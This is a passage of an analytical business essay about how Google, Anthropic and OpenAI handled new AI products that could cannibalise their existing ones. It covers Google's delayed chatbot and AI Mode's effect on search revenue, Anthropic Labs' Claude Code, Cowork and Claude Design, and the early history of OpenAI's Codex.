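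None of these executives gave advertising as a reason, but outsiders did. Amr Awadallah, a former Google executive, told The New York Times in December 2022 that Google had a problem with its business model, because people who get a perfect answer would not click on any ads.

### Caution or cannibalisation?

Google's executives have an obvious motive to say the company was being careful rather than protecting its revenue, so their statements cannot settle which it was doing. Google's treatment of its other AI models is better evidence. In May 2022 it announced Imagen, which made pictures from written descriptions, but declined to release it because of social biases and possible misuse. In January 2023 it did much the same with MusicLM, which made music. Neither could have replaced Search, so concern about advertising alone would not explain why Google held them back.

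The timing of Google's change of course is less informative about why it had held back. Nico Grant and Cade Metz reported in The New York Times that Google's management declared a "code red" after ChatGPT's success. In February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, and in March it opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain. Chatbots had not become much more accurate or any better at showing advertisements in the four months since ChatGPT's release, but people could now get one from another company. If Google had been protecting its search revenue, it would be expected to release a chatbot at that point, because keeping its own off the market would no longer keep the revenue safe. But a merely cautious company would also have released one then, because waiting had become riskier and the public had shown that it would tolerate mistakes.

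Google did accept more risk. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that some of the staff who reviewed Bard had judged it not ready, and that Jen Gennai, who led the review team, had overruled them. Gennai said that she had passed the question to a group of senior managers, and that they had approved a limited, experimental launch. The fears about reputation also had some basis. Bard's first advertisement contained a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

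Caution is the better-supported explanation for the individual refusals, but fear of cannibalising Search probably explains why nobody senior overruled them for so long. Search was growing and looked safe, so a chatbot offered Google little new profit (the replacement effect again) and a considerable risk of embarrassment. The two motives also overlap, because much of the reputation Google wanted to protect was Search's reputation for accuracy, which attracts the people who click on the ads.

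### Area 120, Google Labs and NotebookLM

While LaMDA was awaiting release, Google already had a product lab called Area 120, set up in 2016, where employees could work full time on their own product ideas. The name referred to Google's older custom of letting staff spend 20% of their time on side projects. Ben Mann, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked there. Some of the lab's experiments moved into other parts of Google, including Tables, a tool for organising work, which went to the cloud business.

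Area 120 could not have solved the LaMDA problem. The chatbot belonged to Google's research organisation, and the executives and reviewers who objected to it had authority over the whole company, so a team with its own budget and office would have faced the same refusal.

In September 2022 Google cancelled seven of the 14 projects at Area 120, its product lab, and told the group to concentrate on AI. In January 2023, while it was hurrying to answer ChatGPT, Google announced 12,000 job cuts across the company and wound down most of what remained of Area 120. It kept three projects that it expected to graduate from the lab that year.

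The original Google Labs, a website for unfinished products, ran from 2002 until 2011. In late 2021, Google reused the name for a group, led by Clay Bavor, that included Area 120 and work on virtual reality. Bavor left in 2023, and under Josh Woodward the group focused mainly on building products with Google's new AI models.

Its best-known success is NotebookLM. Users give it documents and ask questions, and it answers from those documents and links to the passages it used. This partly avoids the problem that had worried Google about LaMDA, since users can check each answer against a source they chose. Google presented NotebookLM in May 2023 as Project Tailwind. The very small team included the product manager Raiza Martin and the writer Steven Johnson, whom Google had hired to help design a tool for research and writing.

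Google renamed the project NotebookLM in July 2023 and opened it to all adults in the United States that December. In September 2024 the team added Audio Overviews, which turn a user's documents into a conversation between two synthetic podcast hosts. The feature became very popular, and in October Google removed the product's "experimental" label and began testing a version for businesses. By early 2025 Google was selling a paid tier as part of its subscriptions. Martin and two colleagues had left by then to start their own company.

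NotebookLM shows that a small team at Google could take an AI product from experiment to paid service in under two years. It is much weaker evidence about self-disruption, because few people use Search to ask questions about their own documents, and nobody in the advertising business had a reason to oppose it.

### The Gemini app moves to Google DeepMind

Bard, which Google renamed Gemini in February 2024, was the product that could replace Search. For its first year and a half, it belonged to Knowledge and Information, the organisation under Prabhakar Raghavan that also ran Search and advertising. Christensen would have predicted trouble because the same senior manager was responsible for both the new product and the revenue it threatened.

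In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and the London company DeepMind, into Google DeepMind, under DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. The new division's main job was to build the Gemini models that the rest of the company would use. In October 2024 Pichai moved the Gemini app's team into the division. He said this would get new models into the app faster and bring what the team learned from users back to the researchers. The move also put the app under a leader with no advertising revenue to defend, though Pichai did not mention protecting the app from Search.

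In April 2025 Woodward replaced Sissie Hsiao as head of the Gemini app, Google's main competitor to ChatGPT, while continuing to run Google Labs, which handles small experiments. At Amazon, Steve Kessel had to give up the book business before he could compete with it. Woodward had nothing comparable to give up, because he had never run Search.

The Gemini app had 350 million monthly users in March 2025, according to Google's figures in a court case. Alphabet reported 650 million that October and more than 1 billion in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). A monthly user may have opened the app only once, and Alphabet has not disclosed how many users search less because of the app.

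In August 2026 Hassabis gave up day-to-day management of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the division's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president. According to State of AI, he reported directly to Pichai and was responsible for the Gemini models, frontier research, the Gemini app and the platforms for outside developers. He therefore managed both research and a consumer product with close to a billion users, while Search remained in a different organisation. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that the restructuring followed model delays and a string of prominent departures.

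Jeff Dean left on the same day, after 27 years. He and three other senior Google researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, founded Discovery Loop, which aims to automate scientific experiments, from proposing them to evaluating the results. Alphabet is a founding investor and is supplying computing power for at least the first year, according to a GeekWire report that State of AI cites.

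State of AI argues, perhaps rightly, that large companies now pay for research they cannot keep in-house, because a small company can offer its staff a single mission, a larger share of the profits and fewer internal reviews. Alphabet's investment in Discovery Loop gives it a share in any success, though it no longer employs the people who would produce it. Discovery Loop is not quite a spin-out, since its founders did not take a Google product with them, and it is not a case of self-disruption, since automated experiments cannot replace a search engine.

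### AI Mode: from experiment to search page

While the Gemini app grew outside Search, the Search organisation was building its own chatbot. In May 2023 Google began testing AI-written summaries with people who signed up through a programme called Search Labs. The programme let the public try unfinished features. It was not a product lab, despite its name, and the staff who built the features worked on Search itself.

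A year later Google began showing the summaries, now called AI Overviews, above the ordinary results for all users in the United States. Some early ones were absurd, including one that advised putting glue on pizza, and Google restricted when they could appear. But it kept them in the product while it fixed them, which it had not done with LaMDA in 2021.

In March 2025 Google released AI Mode, again through Search Labs and at first only to paying subscribers to one of its AI plans. AI Mode replaces the page of links with a written answer and lets the user ask follow-up questions. In May Google dropped the waiting list and then opened AI Mode to everyone in the United States. In June it began testing an AI Mode button inside the search box on its home page, and in December it began testing a way to open AI Mode directly from an AI Overview. *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026) traces these steps.

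Google was less certain about making AI Mode the standard way to search. In September 2025, Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind posted that AI Mode would become the default, but two days later he said he had not meant that it was replacing the main search page.

AI Mode uses a version of Gemini to break a question into subtopics and run many searches at once, a technique Google calls "query fan-out". A question about which tent to buy for a wet week in Scotland might lead to separate searches on waterproofing, weight, price and recent reviews. The searches cover the web and Google's own data on things such as products and places. The model then writes an answer from the results and adds links. If confidence in the answer is too low, AI Mode can show ordinary search results instead.

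AI Mode needs Google's web index and page-ranking systems, and it reaches people through the search box they already use. Gans thought a separate team would struggle with this kind of integration. Google avoided the difficulty by having the Search organisation build AI Mode, using models from Google DeepMind.

The advertisements also come from the existing business. Advertisers do not need a separate campaign for AI Mode. If they use a campaign type that lets Google decide which searches suit an ad, Google can place the ad below or within an AI Mode answer, labeled as sponsored. Google can choose the ad using the answer and the conversation as well as the words the user typed. In late 2026, it began introducing ads in the United States that can appear during longer conversations, according to *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

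### What AI Mode has cost Google

For more than a year, AI Mode did not seem to hurt Google's search revenue. In Pichai's remarks to investors, search revenue growth kept rising until the spring of 2026, reaching 17% in Pichai, *Q4 earnings call*, and 19% in Pichai (2026), *Q1 2026 earnings call*. Growth returned to 17% in the second quarter, according to Pichai (2026), *Q2 2026 earnings call*, and then dropped sharply.

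| Quarter | Growth in search revenue from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 14.5% |
| October to December 2025 | 17% |
| January to March 2026 | 19% |
| April to June 2026 | 17% |
| July to September 2026 | 12% |

Google took in $63.35 billion from "Search and other" in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The number of searches grew at its fastest rate in five years, but revenue from them grew more slowly. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told investors that one reason was the "lower monetization" of AI Mode, where a search earns less than an ordinary one.

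*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports from Alphabet's quarterly filing that the average price of a click on an advertisement rose 4% in the third quarter, the same as over the first nine months of the year. The number of paid clicks rose 8%, compared with 11% over the nine months, which implies that growth slowed from roughly 12% or 13% in the first half. The count also includes clicks in Gmail, Google Maps and Google's app store, so it is only an approximate guide to Search.

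A search in AI Mode could earn less for several reasons. When the product works well, it gives a complete answer, which leaves less reason to click. Schindler described many of the questions as "upper funnel", meaning that the people asking them are still exploring and not yet ready to buy. Google was also not yet showing ads in AI Mode everywhere, although it added ten countries in the week of the results. This limited availability should be the easiest of the three to fix.

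Schindler also said that most AI Mode searches were "incremental", meaning that they added to ordinary searches instead of replacing them, according to a report in The Register quoted in Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026). But additional searches cannot reduce revenue, even if they earn little, so if AI Mode slowed revenue growth, some of its searches must have replaced ordinary ones that would have earned more.

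Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary search earns Google 10 cents on average and a search in AI Mode earns 4 cents. If 60 of every 100 AI Mode searches are new and 40 replace ordinary ones, Google earns $4 from the 100 and loses the $4 it would have earned from the 40 ordinary searches, so its revenue doesn't change. AI Mode adds to revenue only if the ratio of its earnings per search to those of ordinary search is higher than the share of its searches that replace ordinary ones. Google doesn't publish either figure.

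Competition changes the calculation, as it did in Gilbert and Newbery's model. If 20 of those 40 people would have gone to ChatGPT without AI Mode, Google would have lost their ordinary searches anyway. AI Mode then costs Google only $2 and leaves it $2 better off. Comparing AI Mode with last year's search revenue therefore makes it look worse than it is.

Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% the day after the results, which Rijo calls their worst day since the company began trading in 2004. Possible causes include AI Mode and the $924 billion of commitments, also listed in the filing, to buy things such as chips and electricity. A day later, one user reported that the AI Mode button had disappeared from his search box, and some news sites took this as a sign that Google was pulling back from the feature. Nobody else had reproduced the disappearance, and Google was putting more advertising into AI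 Mode at the time.

Some advertisers are spending less on search ads. Landymore (2026), in *Google’s Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*, cites a New York Times interview with a marketer who had cut one client's monthly search ad budget from $2,000 to $500. Landymore also emphasizes that search advertising fell below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time, but this happened mostly because Google's cloud business doubled its revenue in a year, to $30.7 billion. Search revenue was almost $7 billion higher than a year earlier.

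The cloud business, which rents Google's computers and AI models to customers, also helped Alphabet absorb the slowdown. Alphabet's operating profit rose by about $9.4 billion from a year earlier, and about $7.5 billion of that came from the cloud. In 2021, Alphabet had much less profit from other businesses to make up for any profit Search lost to a chatbot.

### Did the chatbot replace Search?

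By late 2026 one Google chatbot, AI Mode, had become part of Search, while another, the Gemini app, was growing separately under its own team. AI Mode shares Search's index, users and advertisers, and Pichai describes it and AI Overviews as "one seamless search experience". Haynes (2026) argues in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* that Search, AI Mode and AI Overviews are becoming a single product. As the Gemini app grew to a billion users, the number of Google searches also rose.

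Google's own AI Mode could still replace its traditional search product. If most people started in AI Mode and seldom saw the page of links, the old product would be gone even though the name and the search box remained. Google would then need to earn as much from an answer as it used to earn from a page of results, which it had not managed by the autumn of 2026.

Google Labs, the company's separate product lab, had little to do with this. The Search organisation built AI Mode, the product that took searches away from the main search product. The Gemini app began in the organisation that ran Search and advertising, and it had been on the market for two years when the head of Google Labs took it over. Separation may have helped the app after that, but Google had already released a chatbot because its leaders had a reason to after ChatGPT came out, which they had lacked in 2021.

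## Anthropic Labs: Claude Code, Cowork and Claude Design

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company trains the Claude models. People and companies subscribe to the Claude app, a chatbot also known as Claude.ai, and software companies pay to use the models in their own products. The Claude app is the parent product. Anthropic Labs, the company's product lab, created Claude Code, an agent that writes software and one of Anthropic's most successful products. The lab later created Claude Design, which makes mock-ups and slides.

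### Two people, and then a second start

Labs began in mid-2024 with two members, according to *Anthropic shakes up C-suite to expand its internal incubator* (Field, 2026). Ben Mann, the co-founder who had once worked at Google's Area 120, ran product engineering at the time. *Benjamin Mann on Anthropic and AGI* (Lenny's Podcast, 2025) calls his team "Labs/Frontiers" and credits it with Claude Code and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI systems to other software.

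The team's history during 2025 is less clear. *Anthropic's hunt to find the next Claude Code*, an article in Alex Heath's newsletter Sources, calls the current group a "new incarnation" of Labs, which suggests that the first one had disbanded. Anthropic's January 2026 announcement, *Introducing Labs*, mentions no break and calls the change an expansion.

With that announcement, Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, stepped down as Anthropic's chief product officer to run Labs with Mann. His new title was "member of technical staff", and he reported to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Ami Vora, who had joined the company at the end of 2025, took over the product organisation.

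Krieger had nearly left Anthropic. When he arrived in May 2024, about 30 people worked in product and engineering. By the autumn of 2025 the product organisation had several hundred, and he told Amodei that he wanted to start a new company. AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Builds* (2026), a conference's write-up of one of his talks, adds that he had been watching other people build while he fitted his own experiments into weekends. Labs gave him a reason to stay. A product lab can be worth having just to keep people like him, since Google lost Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer when it would not release their chatbot.

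Like Steve Kessel at Amazon, Krieger gave up the established product before he started on new ones. But nobody seems to have told Krieger to kill the Claude app, as Jeff Bezos told Kessel to kill his old business. Krieger describes the mission of Labs as "find the next Claude Code", which a new product could achieve without taking users from the Claude app.

### How a bet starts and ends

Labs calls its projects "bets". In a podcast interview, Every's *AI Makes Building Products Easy*, Krieger said that starting one takes somebody with "extreme conviction". That person has to care about the problem but need not be sure of the solution, and Krieger thinks too much faith in one exact idea can be dangerous. When Labs looked back at some of the bets it had closed, it realised that they had seemed reasonable but nobody on the team had really believed in them.

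This test is unusual because, unlike the questions that Bower and Christensen's sensible manager asks, it does not favour the parent product. But conviction is poor evidence that customers will want something, so Labs also needs a way to stop people who are determined but wrong.

A designer or an engineer with a feel for products may start a bet, but a product manager rarely does. Dan Carey, one of the few product managers at Labs, described what happens next in a talk transcribed in Sozai's *Designing with Claude*. Someone spends a weekend building a rough prototype and posts a screen recording of it on Slack. Colleagues reply with what they like and what is broken. Labs also holds "pitch-offs", meetings where people try to persuade others to work on their ideas.

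Most bets end at this stage, after a few hours or days. If one shows promise, Labs expands the team from one person to three, and perhaps to five just before launch. About a dozen of these teams may be working at once. Krieger has found that adding people too early slows a project because they spend their time coordinating.

Every two weeks, Labs reviews each project and decides whether to continue it, change its direction or shut it down. Krieger said Labs had shut down projects in basically every review. When a project closes, its members return to a common pool and join other projects. People with a particular skill, such as running servers or writing prompts, can also move between projects as needed.

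Such frequent closures would be chaotic if each project had its own department. At Labs, the person who leads a project usually does not manage the others on it. Separate engineering managers look after people's careers and stay with them from project to project, so Labs can end a project without changing anyone's boss. That should make it easier to admit failure, since nobody has to defend a weak project to keep their position. Closures can still be upsetting. Krieger opened a meeting about closing a project he had worked hard on by telling the team he was sad and frustrated.

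A project usually leaves Labs once its team has more than four people, according to *70%项目注定被砍？*, in which 李 summarised a September 2026 *Business Insider* profile of Labs for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Labs has fewer than 20 members, who rotate in and out. Moving successful products out keeps Labs small, which helps it avoid losing its independence as it grows, as IBM's PC group did.

Mann told *Business Insider* that only 20% to 30% of bets succeed. That rate is tolerable if failures use few resources. Among a dozen independent bets, each with a 25% chance, at least one would succeed about 97% of the time. But these bets are not independent, since they all depend on Claude, and one disappointing model could make several of them fail.

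Mann's 25% success rate also depends on what he counts. If Labs closes one project every two weeks, or about 26 a year, a 25% success rate would mean eight or nine successes a year, which is a lot for a group of 20. Mann may be counting successes that never became separate products, or leaving out the one-person experiments that end within days. Either way, his rate isn't comparable with the 90% that O'Reilly and Tushman found for ambidextrous organisations, whose projects were much larger and already had senior managers' backing.

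Anthropic seems satisfied with the method. Mann said other product engineering teams at the company had set up groups for their own bets.

### Claude Code

Claude Code began after Anthropic's researchers told Mann's team that a new model looked promising as a coding agent. In late 2024 Mann gave the project to Boris Cherny, who had recently arrived from Meta. Cherny first planned a tool for analysing code, but Mann told him to try something more ambitious.

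*Inside Anthropic Labs* (Cuofano, 2026) reports that Mann also told Cherny to build for the model Anthropic would have in six months. The tool was barely usable at first, and for six months Cherny wrote only about 10% of his own code with it. It still became popular inside Anthropic, which released it as a research preview in February 2025. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4, followed in May.

A normal budget process might well have ended the project during those six months, since even its builder did most of his work without it. Mann knew what the researchers were seeing, which gave him a reason to wait that an outside investor would not have had. With such knowledge, an AI developer's product lab can start on a product before rivals know it is possible.

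Labs also passes information back to the researchers. It pushed them to improve how Anthropic's audio models understood Amharic, an Ethiopian language, and its work on Claude Design made the company more interested in what its models could produce visually. Krieger describes Labs as "advanced scouts" for where the models need to go next.

Claude Code passed $1 billion in annualised revenue in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to the investment site Inter Capital. (Annualised revenue scales recent sales up to a year, so $1 billion means about $83 million in a month.) Anthropic wrote in its January announcement that Claude Code had grown from a research preview to a billion-dollar product in six months, but the preview came out nine months before November. The six-month figure is right only if counted from the full launch in mid-2025, as in Futurum Group's *Anthropic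 Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

Futurum Group puts Anthropic's total annualised revenue at $14 billion in February 2026, so Claude Code brought in about 18% of it. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's securities filing shows revenue of $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. That total covers everything Anthropic sells, so it doesn't show how much of the growth came from Claude Code.

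Anthropic had much less to lose from a new product than Google did. In December 2024, around the time Cherny was starting, the whole company had annualised revenue of $1 billion. Fourteen months later, Claude Code alone had annualised revenue of more than $2 billion. Anthropic was also spending more than it earned, so the replacement effect was weak.

Claude Code also took little from the Claude app's sales. A programmer who used to paste code into the chatbot can switch to Claude Code on the same subscription, so Anthropic loses some use of the app but no revenue. Claude Code was a greater threat to Anthropic's sales to other software companies. Cursor, for example, makes a popular program for writing code and buys access to Claude to run it. If a programmer leaves Cursor for Claude Code, Anthropic sells less to Cursor but gains a direct sale. It probably earns more from the direct sale,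 but it has taken business from Cursor, which is one of its own customers.

### MCP, and who built Cowork

Labs' successes include MCP, a standard for connecting AI apps to other services, which Anthropic published in November 2024. Anyone can use it for free, so it isn't something Anthropic can sell. Before MCP, a developer who wanted an AI app to work with a calendar, a database or a file store generally had to write a separate connection for each one. With 10 AI apps and 50 services, that could mean 500 connections. If they all follow one standard, each app and service needs to add support for it only once, for a total of 60 additions. By January 2026 people were downloading MCP 100 million times a month.

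MCP helps Anthropic's products because Claude can use whatever other companies connect through MCP, but it helps rival products in the same way. Revenue would therefore be a poor measure of MCP's success, as it was for Quantum's Hardcard.

Cowork is a desktop agent for office work. A user gives it access to a folder and describes a task, such as sorting files, pulling figures out of receipts or drafting a report, and Cowork completes it there. Krieger said that Anthropic had been toying with a product like this for a long time. Once it decided to release one, it built the first version in 10 days.

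Accounts differ on whether Labs or the Claude Code team built Cowork. Anthropic's January announcement lists Cowork among the products of an approach that involves trying things out, testing unpolished versions with early users and scaling up what works, but it does not name a team. Cowork came out the day before the announcement, so the enlarged Labs cannot have built it, though the original group might have.

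Two later lists of Labs products leave out Cowork, one in Heath's newsletter and one from Carey, who works at Labs. Carey named six products, including little-known work on hands-free audio, so he is unlikely to have forgotten Cowork if his own group had made it. Cowork also runs on the same foundations as Claude Code. The evidence therefore suggests, though not conclusively, that the Claude Code team built Cowork. If so, a team that had graduated from Labs with one product went on to build the one that would change the Claude app.

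### One Claude instead of two

In the Every interview, Krieger called the app a 2024 product that still needed to evolve a lot, even though he had been in charge of it for a year and a half. He had watched someone create a document in the app and ask Claude to add it to the project's stored files. Claude explained how to do it, when it should have done it itself. Claude Code, which he called the 2025 vintage, has information about its own features and can change many of them.

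In the spring of 2026, Krieger told Heath that he did not expect the Claude app, Cowork and Claude Code to remain three separate products. He called the division "a broken abstraction we need to fix". In his conference talk, he gave the example of someone who had planned a piece of software with Cowork but then had to ask it for a paragraph to paste into Claude Code, because the two products could not hand work to each other.

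Anthropic removed the division between chat and Cowork in steps:

| 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| January | Cowork came out as a research preview |
| April | Cowork lost the preview label and became available on all paid plans |
| July | Chat and Cowork got a shared home screen, with projects in one place |
| August | Chat and Cowork began to share a memory of the user |
| September | Chat and Cowork became one product |

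Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Opens Claude Cowork to All Paid Plans on macOS, Windows* that the April change made Cowork a regular product on both Mac and Windows. Anthropic announced the shared home screen in *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web*. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* reports that the shared memory was on by default for individual users but did not extend to Claude Code.

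The last step came on September 16, when Anthropic announced in *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* that it had combined the two products. Until then, users had to choose between Chat and Cowork before typing. Now they describe what they want, and Claude determines whether to reply with a sentence or spend an hour on the task. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Cowork*, every conversation starts as a chat and uses Cowork's abilities when a task calls for them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic merges its chat and agentic products into one AI assistant*, describes the change as part of a push to build a "superapp".

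Existing users kept their chats, projects and connections to other software, according to Anthropic's release notes (2026). The company started the rollout with its Pro and Max subscriptions for individuals. Vonk (2026), in *Cowork and chat become one Claude*, writes that two people on the same plan could get the new version on different days, and that administrators at large companies would have at least 30 days' notice. Hall (2026), in *Anthropic merging Claude Cowork with chat*, counted a drop from three to two, because Claude Code stayed separate. Half of Krieger's prediction had come true in about four months.

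Many users may hardly notice the replacement, because they still open the same app, with the same name, and type into a box. But the app can now do most of what Cowork was built to do, and "Cowork" no longer has a place of its own. Either the chatbot absorbed Cowork, or Cowork took over the chatbot under the chatbot's name; both descriptions could fit. The difference hardly matters to customers, though it would matter a great deal inside the company if one team had lost its budget to the other. Anthropic has not explained how it divided the work.

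The finances were simpler than those of Google's AI Mode. A Claude subscriber pays the same monthly price for a quick question as for a long task, so switching from chat to Cowork doesn't reduce Anthropic's sales. It can raise the company's costs, because an agent that works for an hour uses far more computing power than a short reply. Anthropic partly limits these costs by capping each subscriber's usage, and heavy users may move up to a more expensive plan.

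Joshua Gans warned that a separate team's product may be hard to integrate. The copied paragraph in Krieger's example is a small case of this problem, which Anthropic created by releasing products that worked badly together. But the problem was evidently not deep, since Anthropic combined chat and Cowork eight months after Cowork's launch. Both products used the same models and belonged to the same subscription.

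### Claude Design and Figma

Claude Design had no older Anthropic product to replace. It competes with software from other companies, some of which are Anthropic's customers and partners.

The project started because Claude Code had made Anthropic's engineers so fast that the designers and product managers could not keep up. Nate, a designer who had worked on Claude Code, built a prototype over a weekend while he was officially assigned to another project. It was little more than a command-line window inside a web browser. For the first few weeks, he used his colleagues' complaints on Slack to decide what to work on.

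Three people did most of the work and launched the product after about 10 weeks. That comes to about 30 weeks of one person's time, far less than many companies would spend before deciding whether to go ahead. The team wrote no formal product plan. It showed the software to users and revised it between 50 and 100 times.

The group decided to release Claude Design because of one of its own pitch-offs. By the second half of the meeting, everyone was presenting ideas with prototypes or slides they had just made in it. This was good evidence that the product was useful, but only to people at an AI company who already knew its makers.

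Feedback from early users was misleading. The team built controls for adjusting every pixel, and a few vocal experts loved them. Usage data then showed that everyone else hated them, so the team removed them, having lost about a week. The team could not fix some other faults, which went away only when Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 4.7. Carey concluded that Labs should look for ideas that almost work, because the next model may make them work.

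Anthropic released Claude Design as a research preview on a Friday in April 2026, and by the following Monday the team had made 62 improvements. After a second release in June, the company hired people for a dedicated team. In September, five months after the preview, Claude Design became a feature of Claude, and users could create designs from any conversation.

The launch caused trouble with Figma, whose software many professional designers use to plan apps and websites. Krieger abruptly left Figma's board around the time of the launch, and Figma's share price fell sharply. Investors took the episode as a sign that Anthropic might enter any software market.

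Krieger told Heath that Claude Design and Figma have different uses. Claude Design lets people like him, who are not designers, describe a rough idea and get a mock-up, while Figma is for polished work and for designers working together. He said Anthropic releases its own products when they "say something new", and that it would be "a tragedy" for any of them to become the only product in its field.

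Some of what Labs did supports him. The team removed the pixel controls, the feature professional designers would have valued most. Users can export their work as ordinary web code, and Carey said Labs was about to let other design tools connect to Claude Design so people with specialised needs could finish their work elsewhere.

But Christensen would also expect a disruptive design product to begin with people who are not designers, then improve enough to win over the established company's customers. Claude Design was already moving in that direction before its launch. Carey's team had added a way for several people to edit a design at the same time. The team first built this for its own use, and outside testers asked for it as soon as they saw the product. Working together on a design is one of the uses that Krieger had assigned to Figma. His description may have been accurate in the spring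 of 2026 and still have given Figma little assurance about the following year.

Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told *Business Insider* that Anthropic was in a precarious position. Its new tools could compete with software that its business customers already use, and those customers may need less of other companies' software as Anthropic builds up its own platform. Adobe, like Figma, is exposed to this competition.

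Start-ups had raised the same worry about Cowork. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Cowork's file sorting, document writing and data extraction overlapped with the products of dozens of start-ups. Many of them build on models they buy from AI developers such as Anthropic. They argued that they could survive by knowing a particular industry well or making products that are more pleasant to use.

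Krieger is also optimistic about start-ups, although he accepts that some of their products will become features of Claude. He thinks four or five people obsessed with a problem will move faster on their own than inside a bigger organisation. The case for having Labs is similar. But Labs can hear about a new model from the researchers months before a start-up can buy access to it, and it can offer its products to every Claude subscriber.

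Anthropic does have a financial reason to avoid competing with its customers. Suppose a software company pays it $50 million a year for Claude. If Anthropic launched a competing product that brought in $30 million a year and the company left, Anthropic would lose $20 million a year in revenue. This is also cannibalisation, but a comparison between the new product and the Claude app would miss it because the lost sales are to a partner. The partner's threat to leave is weaker than it looks, however, because the obvious alternatives, OpenAI and Google, also release products that compete with their customers.

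## OpenAI: how Codex took over the ChatGPT app

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free research preview. At the time, the company made its money by selling other businesses access to its models. A million people signed up for ChatGPT within five days, and in February 2023 OpenAI began selling a subscription for $20 a month. Consumer subscriptions brought in about three quarters of its revenue by October 2024, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar.

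ChatGPT overtook OpenAI's older business of selling access to its models, though other companies kept buying that access. ChatGPT threatened some of those customers more than it threatened OpenAI. Jasper, which sold a writing tool that ran on OpenAI's models, cut staff in 2023, when people could get similar help from ChatGPT for free. OpenAI had no consumer product to protect when it released ChatGPT, but by 2025 ChatGPT had become the main product it had to protect.

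### Agents that came too early

OpenAI first tried to add an agent to ChatGPT in January 2025 with Operator, which clicked and typed in a web browser to do jobs for the user, such as booking a table. Operator later became ChatGPT Agent. WIRED's *Meet the OpenAI Engineer Leading ChatGPT’s Biggest Transformation Yet* (2026) reports that few people used either.

The engineer in WIRED's title is Thibault Sottiaux, who ran Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. He said the earlier agents had come "too early". Their models were not reliable enough, so OpenAI had to heavily restrict what the agents could do. An agent needs to be more reliable than a chatbot because its mistakes add up. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it will complete a 20-step task without an error only about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is 82%.

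People also did not know what to use the agents for, but programmers did, and their work suited the technology better. A model can run code, check within seconds whether it works and try again if it doesn't, but it has no comparable way to check that it has booked the right restaurant. Code is also text, whereas an agent in a browser has to interpret a screen full of buttons and pictures.

### Four forms of Codex in under a year

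The fullest history of Codex is *How Codex Happened*, which Dan Shipper, the head of the media company Every, published in October 2026. Two Chinese accounts retell it in detail: 一水's *8000字，Codex逆袭ChatGPT抓马史首次大公开！* (2026) and 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026). Shipper interviewed six people: OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; Sottiaux; Alexander Embiricos, Codex's former product lead; the researcher Mia Glaese; and the designers Andrew Ambrosino and Ed Bayes. All six had played a part in Codex, so the history presents events from the winning side's point of view.

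At the end of 2024, writing software with AI was a goal for all of OpenAI, and several teams were working on it separately. Sottiaux's team was building an agent that OpenAI's researchers used every day to write code for their experiments. Those experiments helped produce better models, which improved the agent. Embiricos came from a start-up that OpenAI had bought. He had worked on the ChatGPT desktop app and a web browser, where he found that models read the screen slowly and clumsily. Then he saw a model read files, run programs and deal with the errors by itself in a terminal, a window where programmers type text commands.

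Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the company in a sense bets on a series of start-ups inside it. Some employees thought it was wasteful for several teams to chase the same idea. But competition between units was one of the conditions that Chandy and Tellis had linked to a willingness to cannibalise.

Brockman said the main uncertainty was what form the product should take. An agent could work in the terminal, in a code editor, or on its own computer in the cloud. In the spring of 2025 OpenAI combined the teams, "two, and then two more" as Brockman put it, and over the following year they tried all of these and a desktop app.

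| Form of Codex | Released | Where the agent worked |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line tool | April 2025; rebuilt by August | In a terminal on the user's computer |
| Codex Cloud | May 2025 | On a separate computer in the cloud |
| Editor extension | After GPT-5 came out in August 2025 | In a panel beside the user's code |
| Desktop app | February 2026 | In an app for running several agents at once |

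The team put most of its effort into the cloud version, which it built in about seven weeks. A programmer could describe a task inside ChatGPT, close the laptop and come back to a finished change ready to approve. It succeeded at OpenAI, where the engineers all had the same standard setup and the agent could start work at once, but it disappointed programmers everywhere else. They had to spend hours recreating their own software, settings and permissions on the cloud computer. They could not correct the agent halfway through a task, and even a follow-up question meant starting another cloud computer. Embiricos admitted that the model was not good enough either.

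The Codex team had drawn the wrong conclusions from testing its product on colleagues, a mistake the makers of Claude Design could also have made. Meanwhile, Anthropic's Claude Code was winning over programmers by running on their own computers, where they already had their files and tools.

OpenAI had a similar tool but had neglected it. Two people had built the command-line tool as a side project, and OpenAI released it a month before the cloud version. The team had also made a terminal prototype of its own and dropped it after a month. By the summer of 2025, Codex's engineering manager had left for Cursor, and OpenAI's reported $3 billion purchase of Windsurf, another maker of coding software, had fallen through. Bayes described Codex as a backwater at OpenAI, and designers who wanted glamorous work went to ChatGPT.

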